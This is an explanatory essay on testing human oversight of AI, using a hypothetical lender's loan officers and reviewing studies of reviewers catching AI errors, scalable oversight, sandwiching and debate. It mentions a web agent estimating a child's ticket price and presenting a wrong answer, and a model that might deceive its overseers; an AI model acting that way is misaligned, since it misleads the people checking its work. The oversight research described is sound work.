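A loan officer knows the lending rules and the usual tricks. A finance student may have read about them, but an online participant probably hasn't. The officer has also used the system for months and may have learned where it tends to fail. If a loan goes bad, someone may ask the officer about it a year later. After a run of bad loans, the officer could miss a promotion or lose the job, whereas the student and the online participant risk a few dollars at most.

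Professional knowledge helps only if the task gives people a chance to use it. In two experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues, physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The outcomes showed that the classification didn't predict how patients responded, but the physicians' judgments still followed it. The website DHInsights reports that the results closely matched those of an earlier study by the same researchers with lay participants. Medical knowledge was little help in this task because the evidence against the classification came from the outcomes in the experiment, which a layperson could interpret as well as a doctor could.

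Professionals have an advantage in reviewing real patients' cases because they can interpret a patient's history. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, contextual information that the AI lacked, or both. On average, the contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the predictions didn't. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Laypeople probably wouldn't have benefited from the context, so an experiment that recruited them could have missed the radiologists' most useful contribution.

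People who review for a living aren't necessarily good at it. In 2014, White and colleagues found that passport officers matched photographs of unfamiliar faces no more accurately, on average, than untrained people. Individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%.

Reviewers also have attitudes towards the people they judge. In *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), 260 online participants acted as recruiters and edited an algorithm's scores for job applicants. Some saw scores that were biased against an ethnic minority. When the researchers asked directly, about 60% of these participants had not noticed the bias, though as a group they changed more scores than participants who saw unbiased ones. People with more negative attitudes towards the applicants were more likely to miss the bias. A firm's recruiters may have different attitudes and may have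 had training in discrimination law, so the 60% is a poor estimate of how many of them would miss it.

The difference in catch rates between two displays may carry over to the workplace better than either catch rate alone. If highlighting the income figures helps online participants because it draws their eyes to the right line, it may help loan officers too. But a note explaining how to recognise a forged payslip could raise the participants' catch rate by 20 points and be no help to officers, who already know how. Before relying on results from online participants, the lender needs to check whether its officers have the problem that the change is meant to solve.

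### The same wrong grade from an AI and a colleague

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, recruited 1,339 working teachers in Greece, who had 20 years of experience on average. Each teacher read one student's five answers to an exercise in the subject they teach, along with a checklist marking each answer correct or incorrect and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10.

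The proposed grade of 5 was always three points off. For some teachers, the checklist showed four correct answers, so the work deserved an 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, it showed one correct answer, so the work deserved a 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had given the 5. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct one.

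| Proposed grade | Average distance, colleague's grade | Average distance, AI's grade | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5, should be 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5, should be 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected less of the error in an overly harsh grade when they thought an AI system had given the grade. The AI label made no clear difference when the grade was too lenient.

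The paper's headline result is that the distance was 22% larger under the AI label, which is the estimated effect of 0.30 divided by the average of 1.38 for colleagues. The raw difference between the two averages is 0.20, or about 14%. The estimate is higher because it adjusts for the teachers' characteristics and where they live. Random assignment should make such adjustments matter little, so 22% may be somewhat high.

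The asymmetry is in the effect of the label, which is different from how well teachers corrected each kind of error. They corrected lenient grades less fully than harsh ones, whoever had supposedly given them. Teachers who reviewed lenient AI grades were still 1.81 points away from the fair grade on average, although parts of the paper read as if they had corrected those grades fully. Perhaps many were reluctant to give any student a 2.

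The estimate for lenient grades is also imprecise. Its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, although Goulas and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between the two cases in a combined analysis.

As with weight of advice, an average doesn't show how many teachers left the error alone and how many corrected part of it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article from one researcher's university, describes the result as a lower likelihood of correction, which is a different measure.

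The paper's figures don't establish the same article's claim that younger and postgraduate teachers, and those confident with technology, are "the least likely to challenge" a harsh AI grade. For harsh grades, the AI label increased the distance by 0.46 points among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.49 among those who rated their technological skills highly, and 0.53 among humanities teachers. The effect was small and could be due to chance among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those less confident with technology, and science and mathematics teachers.

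These figures compare each group's response to an AI with its response to a colleague, so they don't show which group corrects the AI better. For example, younger teachers might end up 1.1 points off with a colleague's grade and 1.56 with an AI's, while older teachers are 1.6 points off with both. The label would then affect only the younger teachers, yet they would correct the AI slightly better than the older ones. The confidence intervals for the two age groups also overlap, and the researchers advise caution about the differences between groups. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference.

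The paper's explanation for the effect is hard to follow. After grading, the teachers rated whoever had proposed the 5. The researchers attribute about 73% of the effect on harsh grades to the AI's higher perceived ability, but elsewhere they report that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both cases. Megalokonomou gives the second account in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), saying that teachers rated the AI as less competent, less fair and less accountable, yet deferred to it more when it was harsh.

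Some teachers may have assumed that software adds up marks more reliably than a tired colleague. An experimenter can test for this by holding accuracy constant. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) does this with 372 Danish primary care physicians, who see an equally accurate signal presented either as an AI prediction or as a common dipstick test.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Most of them first saw a label with an earlier decision about whether the faces belonged to the same person. The label influenced the ratings by about the same amount whether it supposedly came from a computer or a human. Because the volunteers weren't professionals and also had a different task from the teachers studied by Goulas and colleagues, comparing the two experiments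 can't show whether being a professional matters. Goulas and colleagues would have needed a group of non-teachers grading the same work to test that.

The teachers had unusually good conditions for catching the error. They reviewed one piece of work in a survey that took about seven minutes, and the checklist practically gave them the answer. Goulas and colleagues say their study measured deference to the source of a grade, which differs from finding errors when the right answer is unclear. In Dolan's article, Megalokonomou adds that real grading is more complex and that teachers encounter the same tool repeatedly.

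A student who gets a 5 for work worth an 8 may complain, but one who gets a 5 for work worth a 2 almost certainly won't. Similarly, a wrongly refused loan applicant has a reason to object and a wrongly approved one doesn't. The lender should therefore report separate catch rates for wrong refusals and wrong approvals. If half of the 20 planted errors are wrong refusals, B's catch rate of 60% could mean catching six errors of each kind, or two of the ten wrong refusals and all ten wrong approvals.

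### Differences in ability among reviewers

Two people in the same job can differ as much as A and B, whose average catch rate, 45%, describes neither of them. Researchers who study face recognition can measure such differences with a standard test. Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) used one in *The influence of face recognition ability and race* to examine who agrees with an algorithm.

CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports on a study that compared six commercial and open-source face-recognition systems with the judgments of nearly 4,000 people. People who scored higher on the test were much more likely to see similarities between faces as the algorithms did. Agreement also sometimes depended on whether the faces were Black or white, but this varied by system.

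*Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* (Roddel, 2026) reports that people who are naturally better at recognising faces match the AI's judgments at least 15% more often, depending on the system. The article comes from Notre Dame, the university of another of the researchers. The study used 329 photographs. Neither article explains what counts as a match, and different measures can give quite different results.

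A researcher can calculate a correlation if people and algorithms both rate similarity on a scale, or an agreement rate if both answer "same person" or "different people". Someone who rates every pair 20 points lower than the algorithm does has a perfect correlation with it, but if both scales have a cut-off of 50 for "same person", the two disagree on every pair that the algorithm scores from 50 to just under 70. The word "often" in Roddel's article suggests an agreement rate, while the paper's title refers to similarity. Even for an agreement rate, a 15% rise from, say, 60% could mean 69%, or 75% if the figure is in percentage points.

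Agreement seems to be a sign of skill here, because people who agreed with the algorithms also did better on a separate test. But this doesn't show that they would be better at catching the algorithms' mistakes. Faces that fool an algorithm may also fool a person who sees faces as the algorithm does, just as ten of the system's wrong verdicts in the loan example matched A's own first answers. An experimenter could test this by showing false matches to strong and weak recognisers and comparing how often each group catches them.

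Police often have a person check the matches that an algorithm suggests, but Dobolyi, one of the researchers, told CU Boulder Today that this doesn't solve the problem, because the average person may be no better than the software. He recommends measuring how good each reviewer is. His advice seems right for the lender too, and it suggests reporting the range of individual catch rates along with the average. With 20 planted errors per person, some of that range will be due to chance. If ten officers each had a true catch rate of 60%, their measured rates would still typically run from about 45% to 75%.

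### What participants are paid for

The Greek teachers' reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each survey they completed, whatever grade they gave. Presumably most tried to grade fairly because they were teachers. An online participant who has never graded anything has less reason to care about grading fairly, so payment may have to be the motive.

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed how researchers paid crowd workers in 97 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, published up to November 2023. It warns that money can replace the stakes of the decision as a participant's main motive. For example, someone paid $2.50 to play a judge may care more about the payment than about what happens to the fictional defendant.

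Researchers combined base pay with a bonus in 47 of the 97 papers. Base pay is mentioned in 83 papers, so 36 mention only base pay, although the review's text gives that number as 41. Most researchers didn't explain how they chose the amount, and some didn't describe the payment at all. Kaur and colleagues propose a standard process for choosing an incentive scheme, with a reporting template and a public collection of past schemes, so that readers can judge what participants were trying to do.

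The loan example shows how weak some of these incentives are. The table gives the earnings for reviewing all 100 files under three payment schemes.

| Payment | Accept everything | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $10 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 10 cents per correct final answer | $8.00 | $7.80 | $9.00 |
| $1 per wrong verdict rejected, minus 25 cents per correct verdict rejected | $0.00 | $4.00 | $11.50 |

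The flat fee pays participants the same whether or not they read the files. Paying 10 cents per correct answer, as Dreyfuss and Hoong did with their loan specialists, adds little reward for care. A participant who accepts every verdict, spending ten seconds per file, can earn $8 in 17 minutes. One who spends five minutes on each file works for more than eight hours to earn an extra dollar.

Under the third scheme, participants earn nothing by accepting everything or by rejecting everything, since 20 catches at $1 each and 80 false rejections at 25 cents each cancel out. But a missed error costs the participant four times as much as a false rejection, so rejecting a verdict pays more on average than accepting it once the chance of an error is above 20%, instead of 50% under the second scheme. Two experimenters who pay differently could therefore report different catch rates for equally skilled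 people.

At work, the costs may depend on who gets the blame. An officer who follows the system into a mistake can point to the software, while an officer who overrules it and is wrong has to explain why. Say that a mistake after overruling the system hurts the officer three times as much as a mistake after accepting it. If *p* is the chance that the verdict is wrong, overruling is better for the officer only when

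3 × (1 − *p*) < *p*

or when *p* is above 75%. An officer who is 60% sure that the applicant deserves a loan will then let the refusal stand. If the lender instead blames officers mainly for failing to stop the software's mistakes, and the ratio is reversed, the threshold falls to 25%.

Pressure to work quickly has a different effect. If a manager counts completed files, the officer may stop reading before reaching the payslip, and no threshold will help with an error the officer never sees. A participant who earns a bonus for accuracy and has plenty of time will find more of those errors. The resulting catch rate estimates what officers could do if the lender rewarded accuracy and gave them time, which can help the lender decide whether to do so. It is probably too high as an estimate of what they do now.

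The lender can make the test more like the job by building the office's incentives into the payments. To measure the effect of blame, it can charge a randomly chosen half of the participants more for wrong rejections than for wrong acceptances. This captures the financial side of blame but not the prospect of explaining a bad loan to a manager, so the lender would also need to test its own officers and tell some of them that a manager will read their answers.

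### Language models as stand-ins

Language models can be misleading substitutes for people in tests of a review process. Chen and colleagues' results show why, although they studied their five models as reviewers in their own right. Experimenters may still be tempted to test a process on models first, because models are cheaper to recruit than people and can repeat a task thousands of times.

Each model reviewed an assistant's restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, such as good food on a small budget. The recommended restaurant either met every requirement or failed exactly one. When it failed one, at least one customer review shown to the model exposed the error. The researchers varied the trace, an account of the steps the assistant had supposedly taken. Some recommendations came without a trace and others with four short steps. In a longer trace, the assistant claimed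 to have checked each requirement, and in the longest, it also claimed to have double-checked the one the restaurant failed.

The models rejected 99.3% of the wrong recommendations without a trace and 100% with a detailed one, and in 98% of these cases they named the right problem. A long account of careful checking therefore did not make them miss more errors, but it did make them reject more correct recommendations. This false rejection rate rose from 58% to 96% in the most affected model. Across all five models, each step towards a longer trace raised the odds of a false rejection by about 44%, which would take a rate of 20% to about 26%. Nearly all of the increase came from three open-weight models (models that anyone can download), while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 barely changed.

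The experimenters also removed the labels showing which restaurant each customer review was about. Without labels, about 60% of the false rejections included the complaint that it was unclear which restaurant the evidence described. Restoring the labels removed this complaint and greatly reduced false rejections, but the affected models still rejected more correct recommendations as the trace grew longer.

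People may well react in the opposite way. In the used-car experiment, participants who saw more detail about the system's reasoning rejected *fewer* of its verdicts, whether those verdicts were right or wrong. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a lender that had tested a more detailed display only on the open-weight models might have prepared for reviewers to reject too many verdicts, when the danger was that they would reject too few.

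The models' near-perfect catch rate is another reason to be cautious about using them to simulate human reviewers. The Greek teachers also had the evidence for the correct answer on screen, and on average they left about half of the error or more in place. A model processes the whole prompt every time, but a person may be bored by the fortieth file and skip a long trace, or take it as proof that someone has already checked. Chen and colleagues also told the models that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims, while a loan officer may have heard that instruction only once, two years ago.

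The 4,551 judgments provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they come from 19 restaurant tasks and three runs of the same model are less independent than the judgments of three people. Five models are also a poor sample of reviewers, and the result would largely depend on which of them was chosen to represent the lender's officers.

Models are more useful for checking the materials before people see them. If several models flag that it is unclear which applicant a payslip belongs to, a person may have the same difficulty, and the lender can fix the file. If no model finds a planted error even when told to look for it, the file may not contain enough information for anyone to find it. The lender still needs to test people to learn how often they would notice the errors.

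Online participants can also use a language model to do the review, and paying them for accuracy gives them a reason to. Suppose people working alone catch 40% of the errors, and one participant in five pastes each file into a model that catches 95%. The measured catch rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 95% = 51%, which is 11 percentage points higher than the rate for people working alone. If those participants use the same model that produced the verdicts, the measured rate may instead be too low, because the model may repeat its mistakes and the participants will seem to have deferred to it.

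Participants would find it harder to use a model unnoticed in a supervised session, like the one for the law students who reviewed default judgments. Online, an experimenter can ask participants afterwards whether they used a model, record how often they leave the page, and compare their answers with those popular models give for the same files. A ban on outside tools would be unrealistic if the lender's officers use them at work. In that case, the lender could give every participant the same tool and record what they ask it.

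## What the task leaves out of the job

B catches 60% of the planted errors when each file comes already assembled, with a verdict next to it. At work, B would first have to notice that an application needs a closer look. B might then have to ask for a payslip or ring an employer, and finally decide whether to correct the verdict, pass the case to a senior officer or report that the software has gone wrong. If every catch depends on a payslip that B has to request, and B requests it half the time, the catch rate falls to 30%, even though B reads payslips as well as before.

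A task has construct validity if it measures the ability its designers say it measures. The loan task is a reasonable measure of how well people judge a prepared file. If the lender uses the score as a measure of oversight, it assumes that people who judge prepared files well also know when to look further and what to do next.

### Predicting the system's answer and giving one's own

Researchers used to test explanations of AI outputs by having people predict what the AI would answer. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues checked whether the results of these tests carried over to people making their own decisions (*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, 2020).

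Two online experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals and the same yes-or-no question, whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI system answered correctly 75% of the time. It explained half of its answers with photographs of four similar meals and the other half with a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted the system's answer. In the second, 102 people answered the question themselves, and 65 of them saw the system's recommendation with an explanation.

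| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| *Predicting the system's answer* | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| People who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| *Deciding for oneself* | | |
| Correct when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| People who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

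People who predicted the system's answers preferred explanations that showed similar meals, while people who judged the food themselves preferred explanations that listed ingredients. Prediction scores were identical for both, so the first experiment alone would not have shown that similar meals helped people catch errors. Choosing the explanation that people in the second experiment said they trusted would have meant choosing the ingredient lists, which were worse for catching errors.

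Each person saw only about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. They suspect that attention explains the difference, because predicting the system's answer requires studying the explanation, while someone judging a meal can glance at the recommendation and move on.

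They also had 11 people think aloud while doing the second task. Eight preferred the similar meals, like the people in the prediction experiment, possibly because talking made them study the explanations. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, are weak evidence. Still, a manager who sits next to B and asks B to talk through each file may well see more careful reviewing than usual.

Making the decisions oneself resembled a real job more than predicting the system's decisions did, but still not closely. Participants earned $5 for about ten minutes, and their answers didn't affect what anyone ate. People without the system were right 46% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. People given recommendations with explanations were right 74% of the time, which they could have matched by accepting every recommendation.

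### Defects that pass the checks

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) had to find the evidence themselves, whereas the meal experiments showed it on the screen. The 36 participants, who all had at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python, used an AI coding agent for six short tasks. The agent wrote a function, and participants could read it, edit it, run it with their own inputs or question the agent. Before they could submit the code, it had to pass automated checks, which they knew covered only basic functionality.

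The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task and code with a silent defect that passed the checks for another. In the remaining task, the failure was visible because the checks failed and a comment described the problem. Participants saw their results after the first round.

The researchers measured oversight in three ways:

- Perceived oversight is the participant's own opinion of the review. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement and how thoroughly they had checked it.
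- Behavioural oversight is what the participant did to check the code, such as reading it, going back to the requirements or running extra tests.
- Effective oversight is whether the participant found and fixed the defect.

A participant could score well on the first two and fail the third. In one task, the function had to add up a customer's charges, and the silent defect was that it ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor a sensible test with a cancelled charge would expose this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero but the function would return the full charge.

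Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable data.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
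| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Only five of the 43 failures happened at the step that a prepared file tests, where the evidence is in front of the reviewer and the reviewer has to see what it means. Participants had such evidence in 35 tasks and recognised the defect in 30 of them, or 86%. Across all 71 tasks, they fixed 39% of the defects. If the researchers had handed everyone the revealing test result, they might have reported a figure closer to the first. (It would probably have been somewhat lower than 86%, because the people who thought of the right test were likely to be better programmers or to have an easier defect.)

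Participants were usually confident when they missed a defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. Those who fixed the defect were only slightly more confident, averaging 4.30 against 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second. A firm that called in a second programmer whenever the first reported a confidence of 3 or less would have sent help in only nine of the 43 failures.

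Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, at least for comparing tasks done by the same person. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. However, they gave the ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed, but the first figure includes repair time.

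Between the two rounds, the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 27.8% (10 of 36) to 51.4% (18 of 35). About nine in ten went beyond the required checks in both rounds, but in the second round they produced evidence of the defect in 57% of tasks, up from 42%, and recognised it in 54%, up from 31%. After adjusting for differences between the tasks, the increases in recognising and fixing defects are statistically clear, but the increase in producing evidence could be due to chance. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

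Participants may have improved because they had practised, because they had seen their own mistakes, or because they had begun to suspect hidden defects. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no group did the second round without feedback. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks and failed one, said the result suggested that the questions might contain a trap. A person who has learned that the experimenter hides defects has a reason to look for them that most people at work don't have. The first-round figure is therefore probably the better guide to ordinary reviewing, but even that may be too high, because the agent's code was wrong in two tasks out of three.

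A visible failure may also make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

Success depended heavily on the participants' skill and the choice of defect. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. The success rate was 75% for the ignored refunds and 8% for the hardest defect.

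### Following what an agent did

A reviewer can read a short function line by line, but an agent that browses the web leaves a long trace of pages visited and buttons clicked. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of how people check such traces, each with 12 participants. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a web browser for its user.

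In the first study, participants ran several jobs at once, one of which was to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent hadn't found the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. A test that counted only whether people noticed errors would have given these four credit for errors they let through.

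The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished job. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A short text linked each claim to a screenshot. A specification listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions, such as that the family wanted no guest tickets. Participants recognised wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They often defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent's approach was reasonable. A flowchart can easily give that impression even if the agent misread a price at one of the steps.

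Participants also liked the specification best on average and the flowchart least, so preference and performance agreed here, unlike in the meal experiments. But each design came with its own questions, which may explain some of the difference. Participants took about nine minutes per answer with the specification, compared with six and a half with each of the other two designs.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface around the requirements and assumptions. In the final study, participants found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy rose by 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful gain. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. The study had 12 participants, too few to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy.

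The added confidence could do harm in a workplace where reviewers ask for help when they feel unsure. Suppose the lender's officers miss 40 errors a month, but feel uneasy about ten of them and send those ten to a colleague, who catches them all. If the officers still miss 40 errors with a clearer screen but feel uneasy about only two, eight more errors will reach applicants. An experiment that recorded only accuracy on the first review would show no change.

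### Escalating a case or stopping the system

The coding participants had to use the agent and hand in a solution, so they couldn't refuse the agent's work and pass the job to somebody else, as a programmer in a firm might. In the second browser study, participants could answer "Insufficient information to confirm", which comes closer to escalating a case. The researchers had planned to score every answer as right or wrong, but realised during the study that this third answer was valid for some questions.

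How an experimenter should score an escalation depends on what happens to the file next. Say B has ten files where the verdict has an even chance of being wrong. If B has to accept or reject, B will get about five right. If a senior officer decides such cases correctly nine times in ten, escalating them all gives about nine right decisions but takes ten senior reviews. An officer who escalated all 100 files would also look very accurate, so the lender has to weigh the senior reviews against the errors they prevent.

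Deciding whether to stop the system requires looking at many cases together. If the system is normally wrong one time in five, a run of ten files will contain at least four errors about one time in eight, so an officer who treated every such run as a breakdown would often stop the system for nothing. But an officer who forgets each file after judging it can't notice a real breakdown. Few of the physicians in Neely's account mentioned a breakdown unprompted.

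The lender could test this by giving its officers a button for reporting faults. Halfway through the session, the software would start misreading one kind of payslip for half of the officers and keep working normally for the rest. The lender would record how many wrong verdicts the first group let pass before anyone pressed the button, and how often the second group pressed it without cause.

### Reviewing a system that knows more than the reviewer

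Scalable oversight is the problem of how people could oversee AI systems more capable than they are. It seems hard to study with simulated tasks, because someone has to know the correct answers to score them. Sandwiching gets around this by using a system more capable than the reviewers but less capable than a group of experts, who supply the correct answers. When Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2022, people who could question a language model answered difficult test questions more accurately than the model alone or people without it.

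Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) re-examined those data in *Confirmation bias*. On the factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered wrongly, an average of 4.5 compared with 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the gap was wider, at 3.6 compared with 5.8. If people had succeeded by questioning the model closely, we might expect those who answered correctly to have exchanged more messages. The pattern fits a simpler strategy of answering from one's own knowledge when possible and otherwise copying the model.

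The reanalysis is exploratory, and harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The researchers found no such pattern in the other half of the original experiment, which used questions about a long text, so the simple strategy can't account for all of the earlier success. But they think that knowledge the participants had and the model lacked probably contributed to that success.

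A reviewer who follows this strategy improves on the model only where they know the answer and the model gets it wrong. Suppose eight of B's 12 catches depended on local knowledge, such as having heard that an employer had closed, and B made the other four by finding a contradiction in the file. The lender then adds a list of closed employers to the system's data, and the system gets those eight applications right.

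| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 20 | 12 |
| Caught through local knowledge | 8 | 0 |
| Caught by finding a contradiction | 4 | 4 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 33% |

B works exactly as before, but the catch rate falls by almost half because the system has learned much of what B knew. Language models likewise acquire facts as developers train them on more data. If people in a study improve on this year's model because they know facts it lacks, that result is weak evidence of how they would do with a model that knows more. To find out, an experimenter has to measure the other kind of catch, where the reviewer works out that an answer is wrong without already knowing the right one.

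### Reviewers without a head start

Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and Lojban, an artificial language. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. The researchers had collected the model's own answers beforehand, and exactly three of the four were right. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers.

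Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the conversation. The model was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by copying it. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, however, the arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong.

Each of the 192 participants had one such question, and 72 (37.5%) answered it correctly. That figure overstates their ability. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the model switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. The researchers doubt that looking for contradictions would work on a system that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

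In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions and had much more time. They saw a written answer from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then had about 20 minutes per question to research it online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help a non-expert, so better suggestions might have helped more.

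Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it than before, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. A participant might verify two harmless claims in a wrong answer and then trust its conclusion. Some of the effect may come from the web, if questions GPT-4 gets wrong also turn up misleading pages. After their research, participants were no more accurate than someone who copied every GPT-4 answer in a few minutes.

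Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they also scored 73% on average. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the answers, and two did very badly. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but seeing the answers may help weak reviewers and hold back strong ones.

These experiments also used a baseline that is much harder to beat than the one in some earlier work. Several studies of debate, where two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, compared it with a single adviser told to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. A judge who always copied that adviser would be right 50% of the time. Here the adviser argued for the answer the model would have given anyway, so copying it would be right 75% of the time. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method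 had helped people judging a leading model to be right more often than the model.

### Combining human and AI raters

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did get better results from people and AI together than from AI alone. They collected 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers, each labelled accurate or inaccurate by careful human raters. They then built an AI rater that searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. They took its most common verdict and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed with that verdict. When no more than 62% agreed, a group of people recruited online decided by majority vote instead.

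| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, or people where it was unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI rater overall, but on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low, they got 71.3% right and it got 60.5%. This accounts for the gain from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones, though a range of other thresholds also gave better results than the AI rater.

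The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers had to work out for themselves which ones to doubt, and mostly failed. Here the AI rater's confidence determined which sentences people received, so they only had to judge those sentences. That is the part of oversight that a simulated task measures best. They could select "Can't confidently assess", but Jain and colleagues counted this as a wrong answer. In a real review team, it might be the right answer if someone better informed then took over.

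People's accuracy also depended on what they saw from the AI. In a separate set of experiments on uncertain sentences, web searches and quotations raised individual accuracy from 71% to 79% where the AI's verdict was right, and made no clear difference where it was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided people on the sentences the AI had got wrong.

The evidence may account for only part of the final rise to 91.3%. The raters who saw it took part later than the unassisted group, and many may have had practice by then. In a later round, practised raters without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. By that point the evidence no longer improved their ratings, and the version that included the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

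The human advantage can also shrink. If a better AI rater reached 80% on the sentences it was unsure about, people who scored 71% on them would lower the combined accuracy. But people can improve with practice, so the researchers would have to keep measuring both people and the AI rater.

Even the best combination mislabeled about 167 of the 1,918 sentences. The AI rater had been confident about roughly 125 of those, so no person had looked at them. Better human raters or better evidence could correct only the other 42 or so. To catch any of the 125, Jain and colleagues would have to send people some of the sentences the AI rater seemed sure about.

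## What real decisions show about simulated ones

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, showed its judge an algorithm's bail recommendation in about half of cases and withheld it in the rest. A mistake could keep someone in jail unnecessarily or leave them free to commit another crime, which makes the trial a useful check on experiments where nobody's freedom is at stake. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) write in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that they believe it was the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges in criminal courts.

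### Bail with and without a recommendation

The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent one. A formula combines the scores with local policy and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and for even-numbered cases the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the history behind them. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes described the person's job and family.

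*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations in 1,891 cases. These percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Recommendation withheld | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Agreement rate | 69.9% | 75.5% |
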